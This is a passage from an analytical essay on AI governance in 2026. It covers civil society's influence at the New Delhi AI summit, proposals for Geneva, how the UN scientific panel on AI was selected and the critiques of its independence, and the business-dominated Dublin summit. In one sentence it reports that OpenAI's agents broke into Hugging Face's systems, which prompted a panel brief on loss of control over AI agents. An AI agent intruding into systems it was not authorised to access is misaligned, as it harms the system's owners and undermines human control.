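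The claim that organisers added women to panels at the last minute comes from one witness, Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data and called it "a tokenistic nod to diversity" in the Deccan Herald. The claim is plausible because IndiaAI's call encouraged diversity of region and type of organisation but did not mention sex. But late invitations may have been common for men too. Several speakers complained to Nolan that they had learned the time and place of their sessions very late, and some panels went ahead with a speaker missing. Counting the women on the original and final programmes would test the claim much better than relying on anyone's memory.

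Before the summit, several anonymous executives from television, digital media and gaming companies told Storyboard18 that nobody had invited them or their industry associations. The ministry did not comment. The executives had a reasonable case for attending, given how AI is affecting their industries. Companies and industry associations could have proposed sessions under the open call, though such a call can leave out people who are waiting for an invitation. The executives quoted did not say whether they had tried to propose one.

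Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, a digital policy organisation based in Uganda, found that two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Eleven African countries endorsed the declaration, compared with 49 that had endorsed the one in Rwanda, though that declaration was about Africa.

Those eleven made up 12% of the 91 countries and organisations behind the New Delhi declaration. At Bletchley, three of the 29 signatories (10%) were African. The New Delhi summit, which India presented as a forum for the Global South, therefore barely raised Africa's share. Nalwoga suspects poor consultation or a mismatch with African priorities, although some governments may have been slow to decide. She also claims that the organisers largely sidelined African civil society, academics and business leaders, but gives no figures. She does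 mention African start-ups that showed their products, and Rwanda co-chaired one of the working groups.

Supporters of the summit saw its size as a benefit in itself. M. K. Dutta, who directs an AI centre at Amity University, argued in The Federal's *Will AI summit deliver outcomes benefiting Global South?* that bringing so many people together was already a major impact. He expected inventors who lacked money to meet investors, and the public to become more aware of AI. These are real benefits that an invitation-only meeting of 150 people could not provide. But they are mostly what one would expect from a trade fair, and they don't require visitors to have any say in how governments regulate AI.

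Civil society also had more room than before. During the summit week, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi organised two days of meetings, with more than 21 sessions and about 120 speakers (Sarkar, 2026, *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*). Sarkar puts attendance at 500, while another account from the organisers puts it at over 400. By either count, this side event was about three times the size of the whole Bletchley summit.

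### Presence and influence

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, nonetheless thinks that civil society had little influence in New Delhi. Its staff and their partners at the university made this argument in March in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak on more and more panels but still keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

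Hickok and colleagues acknowledge that India held consultations, put civil society sessions on the official programme and created openings for groups from the Global Majority. But the government granted this access on its own terms and could take it away, as it did on the day of the prime minister's speech. They found little connection between what people said in the sessions and the summit's main results.

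They blame the way the series works. It has no permanent secretariat or standard procedure for handling contributions, and nobody is responsible for checking whether governments and companies keep the promises they made at the last summit. Groups often learn late who will host the next one and how to take part. A large company can cope by sending its government relations staff, but a charity with five employees may have already spent its travel budget.

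However, influence can be slow and informal. An official who hears a good argument at a side event may use it two years later without remembering where it came from. Tennison, who does not favour closed summits, writes that civil society's influence was visible in the chair's summary of Bletchley even though few groups attended. Governments may also have good reasons to reject a proposal, and charities are unelected. Hickok and colleagues also have an interest in calling for more participation of this kind, since they organise it.

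One way to measure influence directly is to check whether consultation changed the agenda. AI Spectrum India reported that more than 600 citizens' responses and consultations with over 500 organisations had shaped the themes of New Delhi's working groups. Testing that claim would require the list of themes from before the consultation. If officials already had the same seven themes, the responses may have confirmed the agenda without changing it.

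The text of a declaration is another. Suppose rights groups send a host 40 proposals and 12 match something in the final declaration, an apparent success rate of 30%. If nine of the 12 were already in the host's first draft, the groups were responsible for three at most, and a friendly government might have asked for the same three. The final text also wouldn't show some of their successes, such as getting a harmful clause removed. If hosts published their drafts, outsiders could see what was added and what was removed. Thomas Metzinger could list the red lines missing from the EU's final ethics guidelines only because he had helped write the draft.

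A promise to "promote inclusive AI" can't be checked after a summit unless it is made specific, for example by naming a ministry that will publish a particular dataset by December. Hickok and colleagues point out that the New Delhi declaration has no mechanism for tracking its commitments. The appeal before the Paris summit had also asked for a duty to respond, which would make hosts explain what they did with the contributions they received. This seems a modest request, since a government could still reject a proposal as long as it said why.

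Hickok and colleagues do not make these comparisons, so their argument rests on how the summits work and on their own experience. They still argue fairly convincingly that civil society had no formal route to influence, but how much informal influence it had is unknown.

### Does civil society involvement make decisions more acceptable?

A host might invite civil society even without expecting to learn anything from it, because the public may then accept decisions more readily. Political scientists have tested this mainly with climate policy. In *Effects of Civil Society Involvement on Popular Legitimacy of Global Environmental Governance* (2013), Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer ran survey experiments that randomly varied what people read about civil society's part in international policymaking. People tended to see the process as more legitimate when they read that civil society was involved.

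In 2016 Bernauer and Gampfer, with Tianguang Meng and Yu-Sung Su, published a similar experiment conducted in China. Involving civil society in climate policymaking again increased public support, even though China's government gives independent organisations much less freedom than most democracies do. The effect is apparently not limited to people used to an active civil society.

People care about more than participation. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran an experiment in four countries for *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019). They described economic, security and climate organisations, varying how the organisations made decisions and how well they performed. Both affected people's confidence in the organisations, which fits Schmidt's view that input, throughput and output legitimacy all matter.

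A better procedure probably does much less to make people accept a decision than an outcome they like. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found across a large number of experiments that whether a decision favoured people was by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted it. The experiments did not cover decisions by international summits, but someone who lost a job to AI would probably not feel much better about a declaration just because a charity had helped to write it.

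Involvement may impress the groups themselves less than it impresses the public. For *Does Stakeholder Involvement Foster Democratic Legitimacy in International Organizations?* (2015), Hans Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg surveyed organisations with different levels of involvement in international bodies and found that those more involved did not regard the bodies as more democratic. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, it cannot establish why. Perhaps the most critical organisations had worked hardest to get in, or perhaps taking part had shown organisations how little say they had.

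If, as these findings suggest, the public responds to hearing that civil society was "involved", a host can gain acceptance by putting campaigners on panels and ignoring them. A useful experiment would describe an AI summit to people in at least three versions, in which civil society groups do not attend, speak at side events, or help to draft the declaration. If people reacted the same way to side events and drafting, the host would gain little extra public acceptance by sharing power.

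### Proposals for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. In May 2026, officials from its Federal Office of Communications joined an online workshop with more than 65 participants from five regions. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that the officials were aiming to hold the summit in the second quarter of 2027 and had not settled its format. They said they wanted people and companies from the Global South to have a real part in it, and they were considering how to provide more continuity from one summit to the next.

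Participants most consistently asked for money for travel and help getting visas. Geneva is expensive, and some of the people with the most direct knowledge of AI's effects work for organisations that can't afford to go. If a trip cost $3,000, Switzerland could bring 100 people for $300,000, which is not a large sum for a government. New Delhi's income from exhibition space, about $7 million, would have covered more than 2,000 such trips, although some of that money must have gone on running the exhibition. Visas are harder, because an organiser cannot promise that immigration officials will approve them, but it can at least send invitations early enough for people to apply and, if necessary, appeal.

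Travel funds would help more people attend, while other proposals from the workshop concern influence. Participants wanted civil society to have a formal role in setting the agenda, and they asked the Swiss to show how contributions affected decisions. They also suggested reviews between summits, some independent monitoring, and a public register of commitments with a named owner and a deadline for each. The register looks like the best value because it would need only a small staff and a website, and it would be useful even to people who never go to a summit.

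Several regional groups asked for more side events, smaller workshops, interpretation and ways to take part remotely. These would help people who are new to such meetings, though the side events could easily become another separate summit like the one in Paris. Participants from Latin America complained that there were already too many overlapping AI governance processes. Another consultation gives a small organisation an opportunity to take part, but it also uses up some of the organisation's limited resources.

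Connected by Data and the ISWE Foundation have proposed a citizens' track and held the first workshop on it with the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry. The track would take the results of public discussions in many countries to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and other meetings, including the AI summits. It would reach people whom no organisation represents, such as a parent wrongly accused of benefit fraud by an algorithm. The two organisations borrowed the idea from a citizens' track for climate policy that started at the COP30 conference in 2025.

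Some of the more than 50 people at that workshop worried that the word "citizen" might seem to exclude migrants and refugees, and that public discussions would attract people who already had the time, money and interest. Some also thought that "multistakeholder" meetings mostly give power to those with money and specialist knowledge, which is an argument for choosing at least some participants by lottery and paying them. The climate track's measures of success include what institutions do in response. An AI track would need the same test, because the People's Panel of 2023 had no way to put its recommendations to ministers.

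Whatever Switzerland decides may last for only one summit. Revisiting their memo a year later, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still depended on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have shown interest in hosting later summits. If civil society's role is still at the host's discretion, groups that gain a role in Geneva will have to ask for it again at the next summit.

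## The UN scientific panel on AI of 2026

The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite, but the United Nations has written rules for choosing the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 40 experts who began work in 2026. They must report every year on research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without recommending policies. A UN advisory body proposed such a panel in 2024, and the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, agreed to it by consensus on 26 August 2025.

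The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to publish selection criteria, let anyone apply, and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint for three years. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. Guterres also had to give "due consideration" to anyone a government nominated. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

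### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, slightly longer than the European Commission's four-week minimum. It asked for people who knew about AI itself, its uses in areas such as medicine and transport, or related subjects such as ethics, law and AI's effects on society. Candidates filled in an online form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, in English. Members are unpaid, so a salaried professor can serve more easily than a freelancer or someone from a small charity.

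More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. That is about 65 for each place. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called their review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It may well have been independent of governments and companies, but the digital office helped choose the members of a panel whose secretariat it coordinates.

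The reviewers had up to 7,800 pages of CVs to read. Guterres announced his 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank, about three months after the deadline. The UN assessed every candidate's expertise before it considered the balance of the panel. This order is sensible, but the FAQ does not state what standard of expertise the reviewers required. If 300 applicants met it, for example, the choice among them would have depended largely on region, sex, discipline and governments' preferences. The FAQ also does not state how many of the successful candidates had government backing.

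### A vote on the whole list

The Assembly approved the list on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The United Nations press release *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives reasons for the American and Ukrainian positions but not for those of Paraguay or Tunisia. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the United States did not want to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about "the non-transparent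 way" the UN had chosen the members.

No choice of panel members could have answered an objection to the UN's mandate. The complaint about transparency is more specific and has some merit, because the UN published its selection criteria but did not explain how it applied them. It still disclosed more about its selection than the British government did before the Bletchley Park summit.

Ukraine objected to one person, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said his links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank, were a potential conflict of interest. Neznamov's official UN biography confirms that he is a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for "human-centric AI", and that he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. But the Assembly voted on all 40 people at once, so Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting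 against the other 39. Voting this way stops governments from rejecting individual scientists who have annoyed them, but it also means that a reasonable objection to one member has little effect.

Many of the countries that supported the panel also made requests. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, welcomed the list and repeated that selection should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence, writing reports and handling disagreements.

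### Counting the members

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a short biography. Grouping the nationalities by the UN's five regions gives these totals:

| UN region | Members | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 7 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 3 |
| Africa | 8 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 19 |

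"Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. The group makes up about 15% of the UN's members but has 38% of the panel's seats. The panel is still far broader than the academic and civil society part of the Bletchley list.

Members' nationalities don't always show where they work. Only two members are American, but eight hold or have held posts at American universities, including those from Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Four of the eight Africans work at least partly at universities in Europe or North America. A panel of people who had all stayed in their home countries would probably have different contacts and experience, though these four may know conditions at home very well. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso.

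Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* warned that the limit of two members per nationality or affiliation could exclude world-class talent. The nationality limit must have excluded some American computer scientists. The affiliation limit seems to have mattered less, although Princeton and ETH Zurich each reached it with two members. Each university's two members have different nationalities, so the nationality limit alone would have allowed a third.

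Twenty-eight members work mainly as academics. Seven work for companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Sberbank, and two smaller firms, Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS. Three work for public research organisations or national AI programmes in Australia, China and Singapore. The remaining two are the journalist Maria Ressa and Bilal Mateen, a doctor by training who is chief AI officer at the health non-profit PATH.

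Some of the academics have founded companies or are partners in them, so these figures don't cleanly separate universities from business. Jian Wang, who directs a Chinese laboratory, founded Alibaba Cloud. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, which probably makes it look more independent but leaves it with less inside knowledge of their models.

About 31 members are computer scientists or AI engineers, though some also study the social effects of the systems they build. Five others came to AI from another field or apply it in one: two physicists, an economist, a doctor, and the head of a firm that advises governments. Only four specialise mainly in society, ethics or regulation. They are Ressa; Neznamov; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online; and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who was one of the four ethicists on the EU's expert group.

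The panel had to cover AI's impacts as well as its capabilities, so it could have used more members from outside computing. None of the biographies mentions research on employment, and the only economist listed, Leslie Teo, used to work for a Singaporean investment fund. The members can consult outside experts and plan to do so more widely for later reports. But a labour economist consulted about a finished paragraph would not help decide what the chapter covers, as a panel member would.

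### Bengio and Ressa

The resolution required two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Ressa of the Philippines.

Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and he is the world's most cited computer scientist. If an engineer claims that a training method makes a model safer, Bengio can check the reasoning himself. He also has strong views on AI safety. He has spent several years warning about loss of control over AI, and he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to develop safer systems.

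Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Her reporting showed how social media platforms amplified disinformation and helped authoritarian politicians. She too has contributory expertise, in investigating how technology affects a country's public life. Under Collins and Evans's scheme, she does not need to be able to train a model, as long as she and the computer scientists understand one another well enough to combine what they know.

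The panel's two chairs, Bengio and Ressa, discussed AI risk at an event in New York on 21 September, which AFP reported in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. A former Anthropic employee had recently said that developers thought AI might kill everyone by 2030. Bengio responded by separating what scientists knew from what they could only plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagreed about the extrapolation. Ressa thought the debate had swung between talk of killer robots and complacency, and was turning into ideology.

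Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, added that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer would benefit if the public worried less, which is some reason to discount her view. But Bengio and Ressa, who have no such employer, also asked for a calmer discussion, so her view may have little to do with her job.

Electing two chairs with different expertise does not guarantee that both kinds will shape the text. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in July, argued that focusing on what AI systems can do crowds out the question of who structures them to do it. It attributed this emphasis to Bengio's concern with existential risk and contrasted it with Ressa's journalism about the conduct of platforms. It is fair to ask whose expertise shaped the text, but readers can't know which of the 40 members wrote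 or disputed a given sentence.

### The July critique

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The UN had promised an annual report, and this one was preliminary, which is understandable after less than four months. A week later, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether readers had enough reason to consider the panel independent. Their paper, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), is mostly about procedure. They write that they do not doubt the members' integrity and have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

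Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses. She is therefore unlikely to oppose the project itself, though she may have firm ideas about how the UN should have carried it out.

Tucker and colleagues first discuss the panel's funding. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks four donors for "financial and in-kind contributions". They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is funded by eBay's founder. The report gives no amounts and does not show which donors gave money and which gave other help. Spain, for instance, had offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. The type of contribution matters because lending a conference centre for three days would worry most people less than paying the salaries of staff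 who help with drafting.

The General Assembly's resolution encourages voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". Naming the donors arguably satisfies those words, but it hardly amounts to full transparency. FAccT, which is only an academic conference, lets its members see its budget. Adding the sums would take the UN perhaps an afternoon. Going by the experiments on research funding, publication might not make anyone trust the panel more, but it would let people judge whether one donor could do serious damage by leaving. (Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has itself received Omidyar money, as an editor's note says.)

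The complaint about members' interests is more important. Candidates had to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, so the UN should have 40 declarations on file. The resolution does not require it to publish them, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the report. Outsiders know from Silvio Savarese's biography that he is Salesforce's chief scientist, but they do not know whether a professor on the panel owns shares in Nvidia or receives a grant from Google. The rules also do not specify who reads the declarations or when a member should stay out of a discussion.

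Tucker and colleagues also ask how the panel chose its priorities. They think it concentrated on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and gave much less space to inequality and the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis resembles the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

The report's headings give a rather different impression. Of its eight headline findings, three are about the uneven distribution of AI and of the ability to shape or benefit from it, one is about human rights, and one is about the erosion of a shared sense of reality. But headings do not show how thoroughly the panel treated each subject, and the critics are right that it should explain its choices. Its first thematic brief, published in September, was about loss of control over AI agents, as Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current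 Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reported. The panel had good reason to choose this subject, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. But a sceptic could equally see the choice as another example of what the critics describe.

The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree. In a disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (they presumably meant "unanimous") and add that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues call this a smoothed consensus. If nine members thought a forecast was too confident, policymakers would want to know that, and might also want to know whether the nine were engineers or economists. A general disclaimer lets each member privately disown any sentence, but readers don't learn how many members disagreed with a claim or what their fields were.

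The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. It may have little choice, since few outsiders can test the newest models before release. But it could at least label such evidence and explain how much it discounted it.

The panel does not appear to have replied publicly to the critique. The issue returned on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies that the panel assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding, but the UN should have told readers about such ties in July.

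### Governments and the final text

Independence from governments is a separate problem, and the panel is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. According to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help to set the IPCC's questions and review drafts, scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This approval takes time and has become harder as climate policy has become more political. A full cycle of reports takes six or seven years.

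Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes that these countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the AI panel and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on much detail, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own procedures.

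*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a white paper from the Oxford group that also produced the memo on AI summits, proposed a design that was rejected. It had a committee of 15 to 20 experts, with a council of 40 countries above it. The council could change the experts' report by a two-thirds majority, and any country on it could add a footnote of dissent. The committee would exclude people who currently worked for companies or governments or earned significant money from them as consultants. Companies would instead give information through an industry council, and each of four working groups could include up to three people with ties to industry.

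The actual panel would have lost a quarter of its members under that rule, if the rule covered the seven company employees and the three people at public research bodies. It might have lost more if professors at state universities counted as government employees. The rule would have removed the most obvious conflicts of interest, but also Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs a Microsoft AI laboratory in Kenya and has a kind of experience that few academics in Boston or Zurich have. An industry council could recover some of this knowledge, but its members would comment on drafts rather than write them.

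The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out a different process for the report that countries had agreed to support at Bletchley Park. Each participating country nominates an adviser to comment on drafts, and the chair appoints the writers and decides on the final wording. If an adviser still disagrees, the chair must offer to record that view in a footnote or an appendix. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed.

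| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between main reports | Six or seven years | One year | About one year |
| Governments' role | Set questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate candidates, appoint the list | Nominate advisers |
| Who settles the wording | Governments, for the summary | The members | The chair |
| Contributors' interests | Confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews | Disclosure required, but no published forms in July 2026 | The rules call for transparency about interests |

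The UN panel can publish a sentence that a government dislikes, such as one stating that data centres are straining that country's water supply. In the IPCC, the government could hold up approval of the summary until everyone accepted a new wording. Under the Oxford proposal, it would need the votes of 27 of the 40 countries to change the text, but could add a footnote by itself. For the Safety Report, its adviser could ask Bengio to drop the sentence, and he could refuse and record the objection.

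This freedom is the UN panel's main advantage. The UN stated in its FAQ that the findings were not subject to UN review or approval, and the members wrote in July that they had full discretion over the content. Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work, but the FAQ already contained that statement. The panel's independence also gives governments less reason to feel bound by the result. A country that has argued over every line of an IPCC summary finds it awkward to dismiss the summary soon afterwards, but one that only voted for a list of 40 scientists can easily ignore them, as can the United States, which did not vote for the list.

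Governments can put pressure on the panel in other ways. They can question its chairs at briefings up to twice a year, and they may reconsider its terms of reference in the Assembly session that begins in 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. Members who want the panel to survive might soften a finding without being asked.

UN staff are closer to the panel's work than governments intended. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to handle only administration, and did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office. The office got the job of coordinating the secretariat anyway, with help from the ITU and UNESCO. The report also lists nine officials from UN agencies and departments as rapporteurs, who usually record and summarise discussions. The rule against UN employees as members does not cover them. However, the three people who helped with editing and drafting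 answered to the panel on matters of substance, which is a sensible safeguard.

The IPCC also keeps its conflict-of-interest forms confidential, but it has a committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have such a committee and to publish individual declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does. If the UN is reluctant to publish everything, starting with the committee would be better than leaving members to judge their own conflicts.

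Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also chairs the Safety Report. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separately led groups would be, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who get their opinions from one another. Kahl (2026) describes some of Bengio's British connections in a blog post, *One Expert, Many Seats*. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, citing his position as chair of the Safety Report. He also joined the advisory board of a research programme that funds a project he leads.

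Kahl acknowledges that each role can be properly governed but objects that nobody has shown who checks how the roles fit together. The same objection could apply to many distinguished scientists, since hosts keep inviting people whom earlier hosts found useful. A simple remedy would be to ask another respected computer scientist to chair one of the two reports, though it might be hard to find one so many governments would accept.

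### Geneva, Bridgetown and the Security Council

The panel presented its work at the first full session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The same resolution had created the panel and the Dialogue. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, which was open to every member state and to companies, academics, civil society and technical specialists. It included a segment for senior government representatives and discussions for all participants. Delegates had five days to read a report with nearly 400 references, so a ministry with two people working on AI probably relied on the summary.

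The UN chose differently for the AI for Good Global Commission, which it set up with the ITU and which was due to meet in the same city on 8 July. Its co-chairs were Marc Benioff of Salesforce and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Its other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the president of Estonia, according to Common Dreams, which drew on a report by Axios. Salesforce therefore had its chief executive on the commission and its chief scientist on the supposedly separate panel. This is not improper, but the affiliation limit applies only within the panel, so one company can be represented on several UN bodies.

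In September the Security Council discussed AI's existential risks. Apart from countries' representatives, the speakers included several technology executives, and only Bengio came from outside industry, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. None of these speakers were women or came from civil society or the Global South. The article points out that the Council could also have invited Ressa. The UN had spent months assembling a panel with 19 women and members from every region, but the only member the Council heard from was Bengio, the panel's best-known computer scientist.

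A summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, followed in November. The organisers expected about 150 people, roughly the number who had gone to Bletchley Park.

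## Two invitation-only meetings of autumn 2026, in Dublin and at Dumfries House

Around 1,500 people took part in the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, all by invitation, according to Diario Extra's *Cumbre de IA*. The summit was about ten times the size of the Barbados meeting but, unlike the one in New Delhi, did not let the public register. Four weeks earlier, King Charles III had received about 30 guests at Dumfries House. Each host alone decided whom to invite, but the two hosts kept different things private.

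Ireland held its summit during its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws. *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) pointed out that Ireland was also chairing the final talks on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules, including its data protection law. The EU calls these changes simplification, while critics call them deregulation. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, all subject to these rules, sent speakers to Dublin, as did European companies such as SAP and Mistral.

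### Forty-five speaking slots

The organisers published an agenda before the summit. Carolan found that it gave executives of companies and business groups 37 of the 45 speaking slots, or 82%. The other eight went to three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister (the Taoiseach), three Irish ministers and one trade unionist. No academics or civil society organisations had a slot. Without the seven politicians, who were there as hosts or lawmakers, business had 37 of the remaining 38 slots, or 97%.

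Her count fits what the government had announced. Apart from Irish ministers, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* named one commissioner and four executives, from the chip company Qualcomm, the online retailer Zalando, the payments company Stripe and the food company Kerry Group. If anything, counting slots understates the imbalance, because the trade unionist shared a ten-minute slot with an employers' group.

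The speakers on the panel "AI Transforming Health: From Discovery to Patient Care" came from the drug companies Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Sanofi, and from Nuritas, an Irish firm that uses AI to find useful peptides. They probably had contributory expertise in discovery, which is what their companies do. But nobody on the panel represented a health authority or patients, so it had no obvious specialist in patient care. The organisers could have replaced a speaker from one of the three large drug companies with a hospital doctor and lost very little.

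The government had at first planned a wider mix. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit 2026*, an outline written before the programme was ready, listed policymakers, industry leaders and "academic experts" as panellists. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *International AI Summit* listed only policymakers and industry leaders for the panels, though it still included academics among the expected guests. Economists who measure whether AI makes firms more productive would have suited the summit's theme, and Ireland has several universities near the venue.

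The summit's theme, "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", explains much of the speaker list. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said the summit would show how AI could "supercharge" the competitiveness of Ireland and the EU. A conference on how companies can make better use of AI needs speakers from companies that use it. Many of them are practitioners, unlike most campaigners, and a government is entitled to hold a business event without inviting critics of business.

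But the Irish government presented Dublin as more than a business event, promising to set out Europe's path to "human-centric and trustworthy AI". According to LBC's *AI linked to ‘churn’ and redundancies in recent months, minister says*, it billed the summit as one of the year's most significant European gatherings of AI leaders and policymakers. The day before, Burke had told reporters that AI was behind a very significant portion of recent redundancies. Half of a ten-minute slot might have seemed too little to people who had lost those jobs.

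The host also depended on some of its guests. Carolan reports that Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025. By the government's own account, 16 of the world's top 20 technology companies have their main EU establishment in the country. A government in that position has good reason to listen to these companies and to avoid annoying them by putting their critics on stage. The conflict-of-interest rules in Brussels and Washington would not have covered this dependence, because they apply only to the people a host invites.

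### Asking for a place

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) is a public body with a formal role in protecting fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act. Its *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), dated 17 April, called for human rights experts among the speakers, panellists and guests, and offered to suggest names. Two months later, its director wrote again in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (Malone, 2026), stating that she had received no reply and that the programme so far showed no sign of fundamental rights.

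The department may have answered later, but the final agenda had no speaker from the commission or any other human rights body. The department almost certainly had enough time, since the first letter arrived six months ahead. It also would not have needed to judge who was an expert by itself, because a body with a legal mandate in the field had offered to help.

Trade unions did better by complaining in public. In July they criticised the absence of workers' representatives from the programme, including from a planned panel on AI in the workplace. The organisers then added someone from the Communications Workers' Union (CWU), who shared the session "The Changing World of Work" with the employers' group Technology Ireland. A five-minute slot is not much, but British unions had got nothing at Bletchley Park. Their open letter came only two days before that summit, whereas the Irish unions complained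 three months ahead.

The CWU was also behind a two-day Workers' AI Counter Summit. Its organiser, John Bohan, told Carolan that debates about AI were "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests" and that his event would represent workers' experiences far better. The groups involved included SOMO, which investigates multinational companies, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, and Oxfam. The counter summit was not balanced either, and was not presented as balanced. Sending one speaker to the official event and running a separate one seems a sensible use of a union's resources, although the shared slot was the only time on the official programme when a trade unionist and an employer could answer one another. The Centre for Digital Ethics held a third event, which it called complementary to the government's.

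There were also protesters outside the summit. They thought the discussions neglected job losses and the environmental effects of data centres, according to UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*, which summarises a Deutsche Welle report.

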